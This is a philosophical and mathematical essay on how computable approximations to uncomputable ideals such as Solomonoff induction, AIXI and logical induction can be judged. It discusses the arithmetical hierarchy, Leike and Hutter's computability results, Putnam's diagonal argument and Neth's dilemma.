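# Judging computable approximations to uncomputable ideals of prediction, action and value

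## Uncomputable ideals and the ways an approximation could be graded

Several fields define perfect reasoning in ways that no computer can carry out. The theory of prediction has a forecaster that learns any pattern a program could generate, and the theory of action has an agent built on that forecaster. Logic has a reasoner who sees every consequence of their beliefs, and ethics has the judgement a person would reach after reflecting as long and as well as possible. These are ideal specifications, or ideals for short: definitions of perfect prediction, action or judgement that need not be computable.

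Some working systems count as approximations to an uncomputable ideal, which raises the problem of how to grade them. A teacher marking arithmetic needs either the answer or a way to check the student's. She may not know the factors of 8,051, but if the student offers 83 and 97, she can multiply them. For some ideals, no program can produce the answer, and often there is no comparable way to check one either. It is then unclear what would make one approximation better than another.

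### What programs can compute

The standard definition of a computer program comes from Alan Turing, who described an imaginary device in 1936. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape, divided into squares that each hold one symbol. At every step, the current state and the symbol under the machine's head determine what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Because the definition allows unlimited time and memory, it counts many functions as computable that nobody could compute in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points out that some may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. This also makes it a strong result to show that something is uncomputable. If no Turing machine can do it, no computer that anyone builds will do it, provided that Turing machines capture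 what we mean by computing. That assumption, known as the Church–Turing thesis, cannot be proved because it equates an intuitive notion with a formal one, but nobody has found a counterexample.

The best-known negative result concerns the halting problem. No program can determine, for every machine and input, whether the machine eventually stops or runs for ever. Suppose there were such a program, H, which always stops and correctly outputs "halts" or "does not halt". One could then write a second program, D, that takes a machine's description and runs H to check whether that machine halts when given its own description. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop; if H outputs "does not halt", D stops. When D is given its own description, it therefore loops if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "does not halt". H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. The proof rules out a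 single method that settles every case, though people can still settle particular ones.

Failing to be computable is a matter of degree, and the rest of the subject depends on three grades.

A number is computable if some program, given any positive error bound, halts with a value within that bound of the number. π is an example.

A number is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that never fall and that converge to it, even if the error at each stage is unknown. For example, if all Turing machines are numbered, the sum S of $2^{-n}$ over every n whose machine halts when started on a blank tape is lower semicomputable. A program can approach S from below by running all the machines in rotation, a few steps at a time, and adding $2^{-n}$ to a total whenever machine n halts. Once the total is less than $2^{-n}$ below S, machine n will never halt if it is still running. A program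 that could tell, for every n, when the total was this close could therefore decide whether each machine halts, which Turing proved impossible.

A quantity is limit computable if a program's estimates converge to it, though they may move away from it along the way. For example, a program can estimate whether a given machine halts on exactly one of the inputs 0 and 1 by running the machine on both in parallel. It answers "no" while neither run has halted, "yes" once one has, and "no" again if the other halts too. The answer changes at most twice and is eventually right, but the program cannot, in general, certify that its current answer is final. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, because one can interrupt it at any time and take its current answer. That answer will be close to the truth if the program has run long enough,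 but nobody knows how long that takes.

### Four ideals

Ray Solomonoff proposed the first ideal in 1964, as a general method of prediction. Take a universal Turing machine U, one that can imitate any other machine when given its description, and feed it random bits as its program. The Solomonoff prior of a string x is the probability that U's output begins with x:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

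Here |p| is the length of the program p in bits, and $2^{-|p|}$ is the chance that coin flips would spell it out. The sum leaves out any program that merely adds bits to one already counted. If a 40-bit program prints 010101… without end, it contributes $2^{-40}$ to the probability of every string on that pattern, however long. A thousand fair coin flips would produce any given string with probability only $2^{-1000}$, so regular data get far more weight under M than under coin flipping. The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x). These predictions are attractive because, on data from any computable source, they converge with probability 1 to the source's own probabilities. The philosopher of science Sterkenburg (2026) calls this property universal reliability in *Solomonoff Induction*.

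The sum is strictly uncomputable. A program that has not printed x after a million steps may print it on the next step or never, and deciding which, for all programs, amounts to solving the halting problem. But M is lower semicomputable, because one can run all the programs in rotation and add each one's share when it prints x, which gives an estimate that rises toward M. The predictions are only limit computable, because each is a ratio, and a ratio of two rising estimates can go up or down. Vitanyi, Legg and Hutter (2007) say the prior's main drawback is that in practice one can only approximate it.

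AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the idea from prediction to action. An agent acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again. It does not know what environment it is in, so it uses a Solomonoff-style mixture, which gives some weight to every environment in an enormous class and more weight to simpler ones. For each available action, AIXI averages the total reward over everything that might follow, assuming it will also choose the best action at each later step. It then takes the action with the highest average. The same weights can be used to measure an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments and tasks, and AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure by definition. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the main difficulty is that neither the agent nor the measure is computable.

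AIXI inherits the computability problems of the Solomonoff prior and adds others, because an exact maximizer must detect exact ties between actions and because the usual definition of value covers an unending future. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI as usually defined is not even limit computable, but that a variant is if it accepts actions within a small margin of the best and defines future value differently. In their view, an ideal that no ordinary program can approach even in the limit would be useless for guiding practical research. Work on approximations continues nonetheless, and *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes practical ones as a key area of interest.

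Standard probability theory tacitly assumes an ideal reasoner who is logically omniscient. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1+1=2. The laws of probability require a consequence to be at least as probable as what it follows from, so a reasoner who obeys them must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2, even without having computed it. The theory allows uncertainty about how a coin landed, which no amount of thinking will resolve, but not uncertainty that more thinking would remove.

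A program can work out any given digit of π with enough time, but the omniscient reasoner's probabilities for mathematical claims in general are uncomputable. If a program could calculate them to within a quarter, we could build a machine R that uses it to find the probability of the sentence "R prints 1". R then prints 0 if the result is above one half and 1 otherwise. R's run is finite, so we can write it out as a proof or a refutation of the sentence. The correct probability is therefore 1 or 0, and the program's answer is off by at least a half, which contradicts the assumption.

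Idealized reflection is what a person would judge or want after improved information, reasoning and time. Extrapolated volition is the proposal to let a powerful system act on the result. The main trouble with the ideal, as usually stated, is that it is underspecified rather than uncomputable. It leaves open which facts the person learns and in what order, what counts as an improvement in reasoning rather than a mere change of mind, and when the process ends. Different ways of filling these gaps could lead to different verdicts, and until someone fills them, there is no definite output to compare a program's output with. If someone filled them by stipulating, say, a thousand years of study in a specified library, simulated by a specified program that is certain to finish, the verdict would be computable in Turing's sense. The objection would then be that the simulation takes more time and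 money than anyone has.

### What "a good approximation" could mean

The most natural way to grade an approximation is by its fidelity, meaning how close its outputs are to the ideal's. One simple predictor always gives the next bit a probability of one half. On fair coin flips, the Solomonoff predictions converge to one half, so in the long run this predictor has almost perfect fidelity. On the sequence 010101…, the Solomonoff predictions approach certainty about each next bit, so the gap between them and the simple predictor's approaches one half. Both results rely on a theorem about what the ideal does on those data. On data that no theorem covers, no program can in general compute the gap.

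A common way to make an approximation faithful to an ideal is to take the ideal's definition and cap everything unbounded in it, above all the number of computation steps. Sterkenburg grants that this gives "approximation" a clear sense, since the original definition comes back as the caps go to infinity. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) calls the resource-bounded versions of AIXI and the Solomonoff prior "somewhat ad-hoc". Sterkenburg objects more strongly, because the reference machine U is a free choice. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine that imitates only that predictor within the caps, and the predictor then qualifies as a capped version of the ideal. One could reply that the reference machine should be chosen first. That would give "approximation" some content, but it needs an argument for one machine over the others. Universal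 reliability cannot provide that argument, because every universal machine yields a universally reliable predictor.

This suggests a second reading, in which a good approximation has the properties that made people value the ideal. One example is a one-line program that gives the next bit a probability of (k+1)/(n+2) of being a 1, where k is the number of 1s among the n bits so far. For a coin of any fixed bias, its forecasts converge to the true probability. This is a limited form of universal reliability, and it can be proved without computing a Solomonoff probability. But the predictor still lacks fidelity to the ideal, because on 010101… it also stays near one half.

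The two readings can conflict even when applied to the ideals themselves. Solomonoff predictors with different reference machines are all universally reliable, yet Sterkenburg reports that for any two of them there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. A program can therefore be faithful to one predictor but not to another with an equal claim to be the ideal. A diagonal argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam also shows that no computable predictor is universally reliable, however closely it has tracked the ideal so far. Anyone who adopts the second reading must therefore ask which weaker properties a program can keep.

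Researchers on mathematical uncertainty have largely worked this way. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that it was never clear what would count as a solution, and that a common tactic was to list what a good reasoner should do. For example, if a reasoner knows that two claims can't both be true, its probabilities for them should sum to at most 1, even before it can settle either. A program can't output both 0 and 1 on input 7, so if a reasoner gives each output 100%, an examiner can fault it without running the program. This is about as close as the subject comes to the teacher's multiplication, but it is a much weaker check, because a reasoner that gives each output 50% passes even if the program outputs 3.

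On the third reading, an approximation is good if it meets a standard stated without reference to the ideal's outputs. For example, suppose an eleventh predictor averages the forecasts of ten others, weighting each by the probability it gave to the data so far. Each predictor's loss on a bit is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. On every sequence, computable or not, the eleventh predictor's total loss exceeds that of the best of the ten by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, because the average gives any string at least a tenth of the probability that any one of the ten gives it. This guarantee does not involve the ideal, and anyone with the data can check the losses.

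The drawback is that passing shows only that the predictor meets the standard, which may be a low one. If all ten predictors are poor, the eleventh may pass and still be poor. Calibration is even easier to satisfy. It requires, for example, that about 70% of the bits given a 70% chance of being 1 turn out to be 1s. A predictor that always assigns probability one half is perfectly calibrated in the long run on 010101…, even though the pattern is obvious. A standard of this third kind therefore needs an argument that passing it is worthwhile. The most ambitious attempt is the logical induction criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues, which treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices and requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit them. From that one requirement they derive many of the properties that earlier writers had asked for separately.

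## Convergence to the ideal in the limit

At a minimum, an approximation should converge to the ideal in the limit. Leike and Hutter turn this into a condition on the ideals themselves. They propose that any ideal for a perfect agent must be limit computable, because they see no practical use for an ideal without an anytime algorithm.

### Levels of uncomputability

Leike and Hutter use the arithmetical hierarchy to measure how far an ideal is from being computable. The hierarchy sorts questions by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. The level $\Sigma_1$ consists of questions of the form "is there a k such that…" followed by a condition that a program can check for any given k. Whether a machine halts is such a question, because it halts if there is a number of steps k after which it has stopped. Questions that begin with "for every k" instead, such as whether a machine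 runs forever, make up $\Pi_1$.

The next level allows one alternation. Whether a machine halts on every input is a $\Pi_2$ question, because for every input there must be a number of steps after which the machine has stopped. A $\Sigma_2$ question has the opposite order, such as whether there is a size beyond which the machine halts on no input. $\Delta_n$ contains the questions that have both a $\Sigma_n$ and a $\Pi_n$ form. The computable questions are exactly those in $\Delta_1$, and the limit-computable ones exactly those in $\Delta_2$. Each level contains questions that the levels below it do not, so some $\Pi_2$ questions are not in $\Delta_2$, and for these no program's answers converge to the right one in every case.

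We place a quantity in the hierarchy by asking, for each rational number q, whether the quantity is greater than q. For a lower semicomputable quantity this is a $\Sigma_1$ question, because a program can compute rising estimates of the quantity and halt when one exceeds q. If the quantity is not greater than q, the program runs forever.

### Versions of Solomonoff induction

The Solomonoff prior M is lower semicomputable, so it is in $\Sigma_1$. Its predictions are in $\Delta_2$. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that neither result can be improved, and in particular that no program can approach the predictions steadily from below or from above.

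Further search can make an estimate worse. Suppose that a search has found two programs whose output begins with the data x, each of weight 1/16. One continues with a 1 and the other with a 0, so the predicted probability of a 1 is 1/2. The search then finds a program of weight 1/8 that prints x0, which raises the weight behind x0 to 3/16 and lowers the prediction to 1/4. Later it finds a program of weight 1/4 that prints x1, which raises the weight behind x1 to 5/16 and the prediction to 5/8. The sums of weights never decreased, but if the true value is near 5/8, the second estimate was much worse than the first.

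M is also not a true probability measure. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). Solomonoff fixed this by rescaling the two values so that they add up to the probability of x. The normalized version predicts just as well as M and is also limit computable.

The other remedy is to exclude every program that prints only finitely many bits, which gives the measure mixture. A program belongs in this mixture only if, for every n, there is a step by which it has printed n bits. This is a $\Pi_2$ condition, and Leike and Hutter show that the measure mixture is not limit computable for at least one reference machine.

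They build the machine for this purpose. Half of its random programs run an ordinary universal machine, and half of those flip every output bit, so this part gives any string and its complement the same weight. The remaining programs each encode one case of a $\Pi_2$ question that is not in $\Delta_2$. Program n prints a fixed string and then prints zeros for as long as it keeps finding the witnesses that a "yes" requires. If the answer is yes, the program prints forever and stays in the mixture, so its string outweighs the complement by a known amount. If the answer is no, the program stops printing and drops out of the mixture, and the two weights are equal. Estimates that converged to the measure mixture would therefore also converge to the answers, which is impossible.

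So the condition gives a reason to prefer one repair of M over another, even though the second might seem cleaner to someone who knows only the definitions.

### AIXI

AIXI is uncomputable for every choice of reference machine. Suppose a program could carry out AIXI's policy. Then a computable environment could run that program, give no reward as long as the agent acts as the program does, and give the maximum reward at every step once the agent departs from it. AIXI assigns this environment some positive weight w. As AIXI acts there, it learns to predict the rewards that its own policy brings, so the value it expects falls toward zero. AIXI always assigns departing a value of at least w, so it must depart once the expected value is below w. This contradicts the assumption that the program carries out AIXI's policy.

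Two features of the definition can push AIXI beyond limit computability as well. The first is that two actions can have exactly equal values. If one action is better than another, good enough estimates of their values will eventually rank them correctly. But if the two are equal, the estimates may keep crossing forever, and the output of a program that always picks the action currently ahead may never converge, even though either action would be fine. Picking an exact maximum can therefore be one level higher in the hierarchy than estimating the values.

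The second is the usual way of scoring an endless future, which Leike and Hutter call the iterative value function. It adds up rewards to time m, averages over the histories still going at time m, and then lets m grow without limit. AIXI's mixture, like M, gives some probability to the environment stopping, and the iterative function ends up ignoring all rewards in a history that stops. Suppose that one action gives a reward of 1 and the environment then ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues for ever without further reward. The iterative function favours the second action, although the first gives a hundred times the reward. As with the measure mixture, the difficulty is having to know what lasts for ever.

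The recursive value function instead counts each reward when it arrives, weighted by the chance of getting that far. Since rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can then only add to the total. Like M's predictions, the value becomes a ratio of two rising quantities and is therefore limit computable.

Leike and Hutter remove the remaining obstacle, ties between actions, by accepting any policy whose value is always within some small ε of the best. A program can keep its current choice until another action's estimated value exceeds that of the current choice by a set margin. Because the estimates converge, the program switches only finitely often and ends on an action that is nearly as good as any other. If the margins at each step are small enough, the whole policy stays within ε of the best. The tolerance can also shrink to zero over time at any computable rate.

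The table gives the results from *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017), the preprint of a journal article published in 2018. An object is "hard" for a level if a program with access to the object could answer every question on that level.

| Object | Lies within | Proven lower bound | Reference machines for which the lower bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|
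| Solomonoff prior M | $\Sigma_1$ | not computable | all |
| M's predictions; normalized M | $\Delta_2$ | neither $\Sigma_1$ nor $\Pi_1$ | all |
| Measure mixture | $\Pi_2$ | not limit computable | a purpose-built one |
| AIXI, iterative value, exact | $\Delta_4$ | $\Pi_2$-hard | a purpose-built one |
| AIXI, iterative value, within ε | $\Delta_3$ | $\Pi_2$-hard | a purpose-built one |
| AIXI, recursive value, exact | $\Delta_3$ | $\Sigma_1$-hard | a purpose-built one |
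| AIXI, recursive value, within ε | $\Delta_2$ | $\Sigma_1$-hard | a purpose-built one |

The journal version adopts the recursive value function throughout, calling it arguably the correct one, and its abstract states that AIXI is not limit computable, but the theorems prove less than this. The iterative version is not limit computable for some reference machines. For the exact recursive version, the lower bound is only $\Sigma_1$-hardness, which a limit-computable agent can also have. Leike and Hutter prove that ties can make an exact maximizer solve $\Pi_2$-hard problems, but only for an agent in one specially designed environment, not for AIXI's own mixture. These results leave open whether exact recursive AIXI is limit computable. Leike and Hutter also list as an open question whether the lower bound for the measure mixture holds for every universal machine.

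I doubt that the exact case matters much. An agent that keeps switching forever between two equally good actions never converges in its choices, but it does as well as possible by the ideal's own measure. Whether an ideal passes Leike and Hutter's test can therefore depend on whether one compares actions or values, and values seem better to compare for most purposes.

An agent that meets the condition may still behave badly, and AIXI may explore too little to find its best options. Leike and Hutter therefore give a second limit-computable agent, which explores for a period whenever it expects to learn enough from doing so and otherwise follows a nearly optimal policy for AIXI's mixture. If its discounting of future rewards satisfies a certain assumption, its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero in every computable environment.

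### What convergence leaves out

If a quantity is limit computable but not computable, no program that approximates it can also calculate an error bound that shrinks to zero. With such a bound, one could run the program until the bound fell below any chosen tolerance, which would make the quantity computable. For the same reason, no computable formula can give how long to wait for a given accuracy, so there is no general way to know when to stop.

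Cruder bounds exist. In the example above, the programs found so far have a total weight of 1/2, so at most another 1/2 remains. The prediction would end at 5/16 if all of the remaining weight went to x0, and at 13/16 if it all went to x1. Running the search for longer can narrow this range by showing that some programs print something else. But other programs run forever without printing anything, and no method identifies all of them, so the bounds must always allow for some of their weight.

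A second problem is that convergence does not constrain any finite stretch of behaviour. If a program's estimates converge, replacing its first trillion outputs with random numbers leaves the limit unchanged. An examiner who watches a program for a finite time, however long, therefore cannot pass or fail it on this standard alone.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a reasoner that starts by assigning probability 0 to every mathematical sentence, then searches through all possible proofs and raises a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof of it. In the limit, it gives probability 1 to exactly the provable sentences. But until it reaches a given digit of π, it gives probability 0 to each of the ten possible values. The reasoners that Garrabrant and colleagues construct learn to give each value about 10% if late digits are hard to predict.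 Both kinds of reasoner are eventually right about every digit, so convergence in the limit does not distinguish them, even though only the second kind is useful before the digit has been calculated.

One could add requirements that apply at finite stages. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) describes an approach by Abram Demski in which the nth set of probabilities must give probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of length n or less. An examiner can check this, at least for small n. But the reasoner that only searches for proofs could also pass, if it checked every proof of length n or less before assigning its nth set of probabilities. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, the hard part is recognizing patterns well before slow deduction can confirm them.

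### An ideal that no program can approach

When used as a condition on ideals rather than to grade programs, convergence still rules out some ideals, including some for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. If every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, it seems reasonable that a reasoner who checks more and more of them should approach certainty that this is true. This is a $\Pi_1$ claim, since a program can check each instance. *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announces a theorem by Will Sawin and Demski about such claims. If a computable sequence of probabilities converges to 1 on every true $\Pi_1$ claim, and the limits satisfy some plausible coherence properties, then some short true $\Pi_2$ claims get arbitrarily low limiting probabilities. The claim that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart has the $\Pi_2$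 form, because it means that for every number there is a larger such pair.

Some true $\Pi_2$ claims must get low limiting probabilities. A true $\Sigma_2$ claim follows from a true $\Pi_1$ claim about some particular number, so it also gets limiting probability 1. If every true $\Pi_2$ claim got at least 5% in the limit, every false $\Sigma_2$ claim would get at most 95%, because its negation is a true $\Pi_2$ claim. A program could then answer "true" whenever its current estimate for a $\Sigma_2$ claim was above 97% and "false" otherwise, and its answer to each claim would eventually be right and stay right. But some $\Sigma_2$ questions are not limit computable. The same contradiction arises with any smaller positive figure in place of 5%.

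Sawin and Demski's theorem rules out computable approximations to the prior in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012; journal version 2013). In their system, the probability that all numbers have a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers have it. Conditioning the prior on basic axioms of arithmetic gives probability 1 to every true claim a program can check, and therefore to every true $\Pi_1$ claim. Every true $\Pi_2$ claim also gets probability 1, because each of its instances is a true claim that some number has a checkable property. No true $\Pi_2$ claim gets a low probability, so by the theorem no computable sequence converges to these values. The same argument extends to any number of quantifier alternations, so the conditioned prior gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic.

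Coherence alone does not have this effect. In 2012, Demski proposed a coherent prior that, according to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a program can approximate. The theorem implies that this prior must either give some true $\Pi_1$ claims probabilities below 1 or give some true $\Pi_2$ claims very low probabilities.

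## What every computable predictor must give up

No program can be a universally reliable predictor. Hilary Putnam published the proof in 1963 as an objection to Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who wanted a formula for how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. The proof applies to every predictor a computer could run, including every capped version of a Solomonoff predictor.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

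In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg reconstructs Putnam's argument from two conditions on a prediction method. First, if the data follow a pattern that some program could generate, the method's probability for the next instance should eventually rise above one half and stay there. Second, the method should be computable.

No method meets both conditions, because for any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence that the predictor fails to predict. The program runs the predictor on the bits so far, then writes a 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and a 0 otherwise. It repeats this for every bit, without end. The resulting sequence is computable, and anyone with the program could predict all of it with certainty. But the predictor gives each bit a probability of at most one half, which is no better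 than chance.

Some computable predictors supply their probabilities only to a requested precision, so the builder can't always detect an exact tie. The builder can instead compute each probability to within half a percentage point, and then the predictor gives no chosen bit a probability above 50.5%.

Laplace's rule is a one-line predictor that gives the next bit probability (k+1)/(n+2) of being 1 after n bits containing k 1s. The builder's first four steps against it follow.

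| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit the builder writes | Probability that bit had |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |

The sequence 0101… alternates forever. Laplace's rule gives the first four bits a joint probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/30, a loss of about 4.9 bits. Assigning probability 1/2 to each bit loses 4 bits. After a hundred bits the losses are about 103 and 100 bits, so Laplace's rule does slightly worse than guessing on one of the simplest patterns.

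This particular gap is easy to repair. A hybrid predictor can start with half its weight on Laplace's rule and half on the hypothesis "0101… for ever". After the bits 0101, the pattern has a weight of 30/31, and the hybrid gives the next 0 a probability of about 98%. The hybrid always gives a string at least half the probability that Laplace's rule gives it, so its total loss is never more than one bit greater. But the hybrid is also a computable predictor, so the builder can produce a new sequence against it. This sequence is 100101…, with 0 and 1 alternating from the third bit, and its first bit already refutes the pattern.

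A mixture of every computable predictor would make all the repairs at once, but it is not computable. Building it would take a list of the programs that always return a forecast. If a program could produce this list, the mixture would be both computable and universally reliable. Putnam's argument shows that no predictor can be both, so no program can produce the list.

One of Putnam's examples was a law that the objects at prime-numbered places in a series are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and proposed to consider only laws of finite span, on which each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. Laplace's rule still fails under this restriction, because 0101… has a span of one. But some computable predictors converge on every deterministic law of finite span, so the sequences that defeat them must lack a finite span. Limiting computing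 time works in the same way. For any fixed computable limit, a program can mix all the patterns whose bits can be generated within it, and the resulting predictor will converge on every one of them. The sequence built to defeat this predictor takes longer to compute than the limit allows. A program can therefore cover any particular pattern, and even very large classes of patterns. Someone who is confident that the data belong to one of these classes may not mind the loss, but needs grounds for that confidence other than the predictor itself.

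Putnam thought his conditions were fair because scientists meet them. Scientists propose hypotheses as they go along, and they can always predict with the earliest one that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, they eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg, drawing on work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, objects that this method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses, and a supply that contains every computable hypothesis is itself uncomputable. If scientists may rely on such a supply, a Bayesian mixture should be allowed to use it too, and it would then also converge. Without the supply, the scientists' method would fail to converge on some computable hypotheses, as every computable method does.

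### Weakening the demand for computability

Solomonoff's mixture includes every program, even those that stop printing, so it needs no list of well-behaved ones. Including these programs makes the prior M lower semicomputable rather than computable. Putnam's construction can't be carried out against such a prior because it requires determining when a probability is at most one half. Estimates that only rise can never establish this, since a later estimate may be higher. The class of lower semicomputable priors can therefore contain a universal member such as M, which gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it.

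A forecast, however, is a ratio of two values of M. Sterkenburg uses Putnam's original construction to show that the forecasts are not lower semicomputable. Suppose a program could approach them from below. The builder considers longer and longer runs of 1s, and for each it computes rising estimates of the probability that another 1 follows. Since 1111… is a computable sequence and the predictor is universally reliable, some estimate eventually exceeds one half, and the forecast itself is then above one half as well. The builder writes a 0 at that point, then repeats the search with further runs of 1s after the 0, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor is wrong on it infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that it is universally reliable.

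If the forecasts are only limit computable, this construction fails too, because an estimate that exceeds one half may later fall back. This is why the Solomonoff predictor can exist, but it is not the best member of its own class. Given the answers to all halting questions, one could compute the forecasts of any limit-computable predictor and build a sequence against it as before. That sequence is limit computable, so no limit-computable predictor converges on every limit-computable sequence. The same argument applies at each higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

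A defender could accept this asymmetry and say that a limit-computable method that handles all computable data may be enough. Sterkenburg replies by considering what using such a method would involve. A forecaster who has to announce a probability today must stop refining the estimate at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the announcements are computable, and Putnam's argument applies to them. This holds even if the program allows more computing time for each new forecast, because the whole schedule is still one program. If no program could make the stopping decisions, the method is not within our reach in the sense that "approachable by a program" suggested.

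This seems right to me only as a point about universal reliability, because a forecaster with a growing schedule may still do very well on the data it receives.

### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff prediction has two well-known problems, and each has a standard answer. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the answers are incompatible. The argument runs as follows:

1. Solomonoff forecasts depend on the choice of reference machine. Defenders answer that the forecasts of different machines converge as data accumulate.
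2. No program can compute the forecasts. Defenders answer that programs can approximate them.
3. Two computable approximations need not converge with each other, however much data they share.
4. So anyone who relies on approximation loses the answer about convergence, and anyone who relies on convergence is left with predictors that nobody can use.

The dependence in premise 1 can be extreme. Suppose that on some reference machine a 10-bit program prints ten 0s and then 1s for ever, while the shortest program for endless 0s has 50 bits. If only these two programs matter, the odds that a 1 follows the first ten 0s are $2^{40}$ to 1, about a trillion to one. On a machine that swaps the two lengths, the odds are the same in favour of a 0. The definition of the Solomonoff prior gives no reason to prefer either machine.

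In this example a single further bit settles the disagreement, and the convergence answer generalizes from such cases. Any universal machine can imitate any other by using a translation program of some fixed length. If k bits are enough to translate in either direction, each prior gives every string at least $2^{-k}$ times the probability that the other gives it, so the two agree about which events have probability zero. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that two reasoners who agree on this much will each be certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that their largest disagreement about any future event goes to zero. Neth points out that this offers no help after any finite number of observations, but grants for the sake of argument that it gives the predictions a kind of objectivity.

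*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives a recent version of the answer in premise 2. It notes that the prior is semicomputable, so computable functions can approximate it increasingly well. This holds for the prior but not for the forecasts.

Premise 3 matters most, and Putnam's argument supplies the examples. For example, Laplace's rule gives the endless sequence 0101… a probability of zero, since each new bit at least halves the probability of the string so far. The hybrid initially gives the sequence a probability of one half, which approaches 1 as the bits come in, while the probability under Laplace's rule stays at zero. Although both predictors receive the same data, the gap between their forecasts for the next bit grows from a quarter at the start towards a half.

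Every computable predictor, including every capped version of a Solomonoff predictor, has a partner of this kind. The sequence that defeats the capped version is computable, so the full Solomonoff mixture gives it positive weight. Because the partner includes that sequence, it is, if anything, a more faithful approximation of the full mixture than the capped version is.

Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, show that ideally rational agents can polarize even when they share an endless stream of evidence. The underlying result, which they call the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law, is that each agent assigns probability 1 to the agents' largest disagreement about the future going either to zero or to its maximum of one.

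Polarization in this sense is not always a practical problem, because it concerns all events, including ones that no finite amount of data could settle. Suppose Laplace's rule and a predictor that always gives 1 a probability of one half both predict fair coin flips. The constant predictor gives probability one to the long-run share of 1s being exactly one half. Laplace's rule treats every possible share as equally likely beforehand, so it gives any exact share probability zero, and still does after any finite number of flips. The largest difference between the probabilities they give the same event is therefore always one. Yet their forecasts for the next flip converge, and a person who only bets on the next flip would soon not care which to use. The hybrid example is a stronger objection to the convergence answer because the disagreement there extends to the next bit.

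The dilemma seems to have drawn little published response. Sterkenburg discusses it in a footnote, where he derives the failure of convergence from the fact that finite approximations lose universal reliability. Neth considers two possible replies.

One option that can work is to restrict which approximations are admissible. If two predictors mix the same collection of computable hypotheses and differ only in the positive weights they assign, they give probability zero to the same events, so the merging theorem applies. One could therefore admit only predictors that mix all the patterns a program can generate within some fixed time limit. The choice of reference machine would then affect only the weights, and its influence on predictions would fade as data accumulate.

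But now the results depend on the time limit. A predictor with a more generous limit converges on some sequences where one with a stricter limit never does, so two people who choose different limits may polarize on those sequences. The restriction is also hard to justify within Solomonoff's theory. If all admissible predictors are to merge, it must exclude the hybrid partner of any computable predictor it admits. Yet the partner is at most one bit worse than the original and converges on a sequence where the original doesn't, so it is the better predictor by the standard of universal reliability. A restriction could still be reasonable on other grounds, such as what is known about the source of the data, but that would be the kind of ordinary inductive assumption that a universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

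The other reply is that an agent might "really" hold an uncomputable prior and use computable approximations only to report it. Similarly, someone who writes π as 3.14 need not believe that π equals 3.14. If two agents' real priors were Solomonoff priors, their opinions would merge even if their reports did not.

It is unclear what would make it true that an agent holds such a prior, since a finite record of forecasts fits infinitely many priors. The most promising candidate is probably a disposition to revise its forecast toward the value the prior gives, as it gets more and more time on the same question. A program that runs through all programs in rotation has a disposition like this, so the claim need not be empty. But an agent acts on the forecast it has when it stops. Two agents with different reference machines may therefore act differently forever on the same evidence, even though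 their forecasts would have agreed if each had had unlimited time for every question. The reply keeps the prior objective only by separating it from anything the agents do.

### The gold standard

Many defenders of Solomonoff induction would say they never meant anyone to use the predictor directly. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability, his term for the prior, could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues similarly describe the theory as a foundation for building an ideal universal prediction system.

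An ideal can be informative even if nobody attains it, and the Solomonoff predictor does more than converge to the true probabilities. On an infinite sequence of data from any computable source, the squared differences between its forecasts and the true probabilities have a finite expected sum, with a bound that depends only on the weight of that source in the predictor's mixture. The expected number of forecasts that miss the true probability by more than ten percentage points is therefore also finite. Sterkenburg also accepts that some important advances in machine learning may have come from attempts to approximate the ideal.

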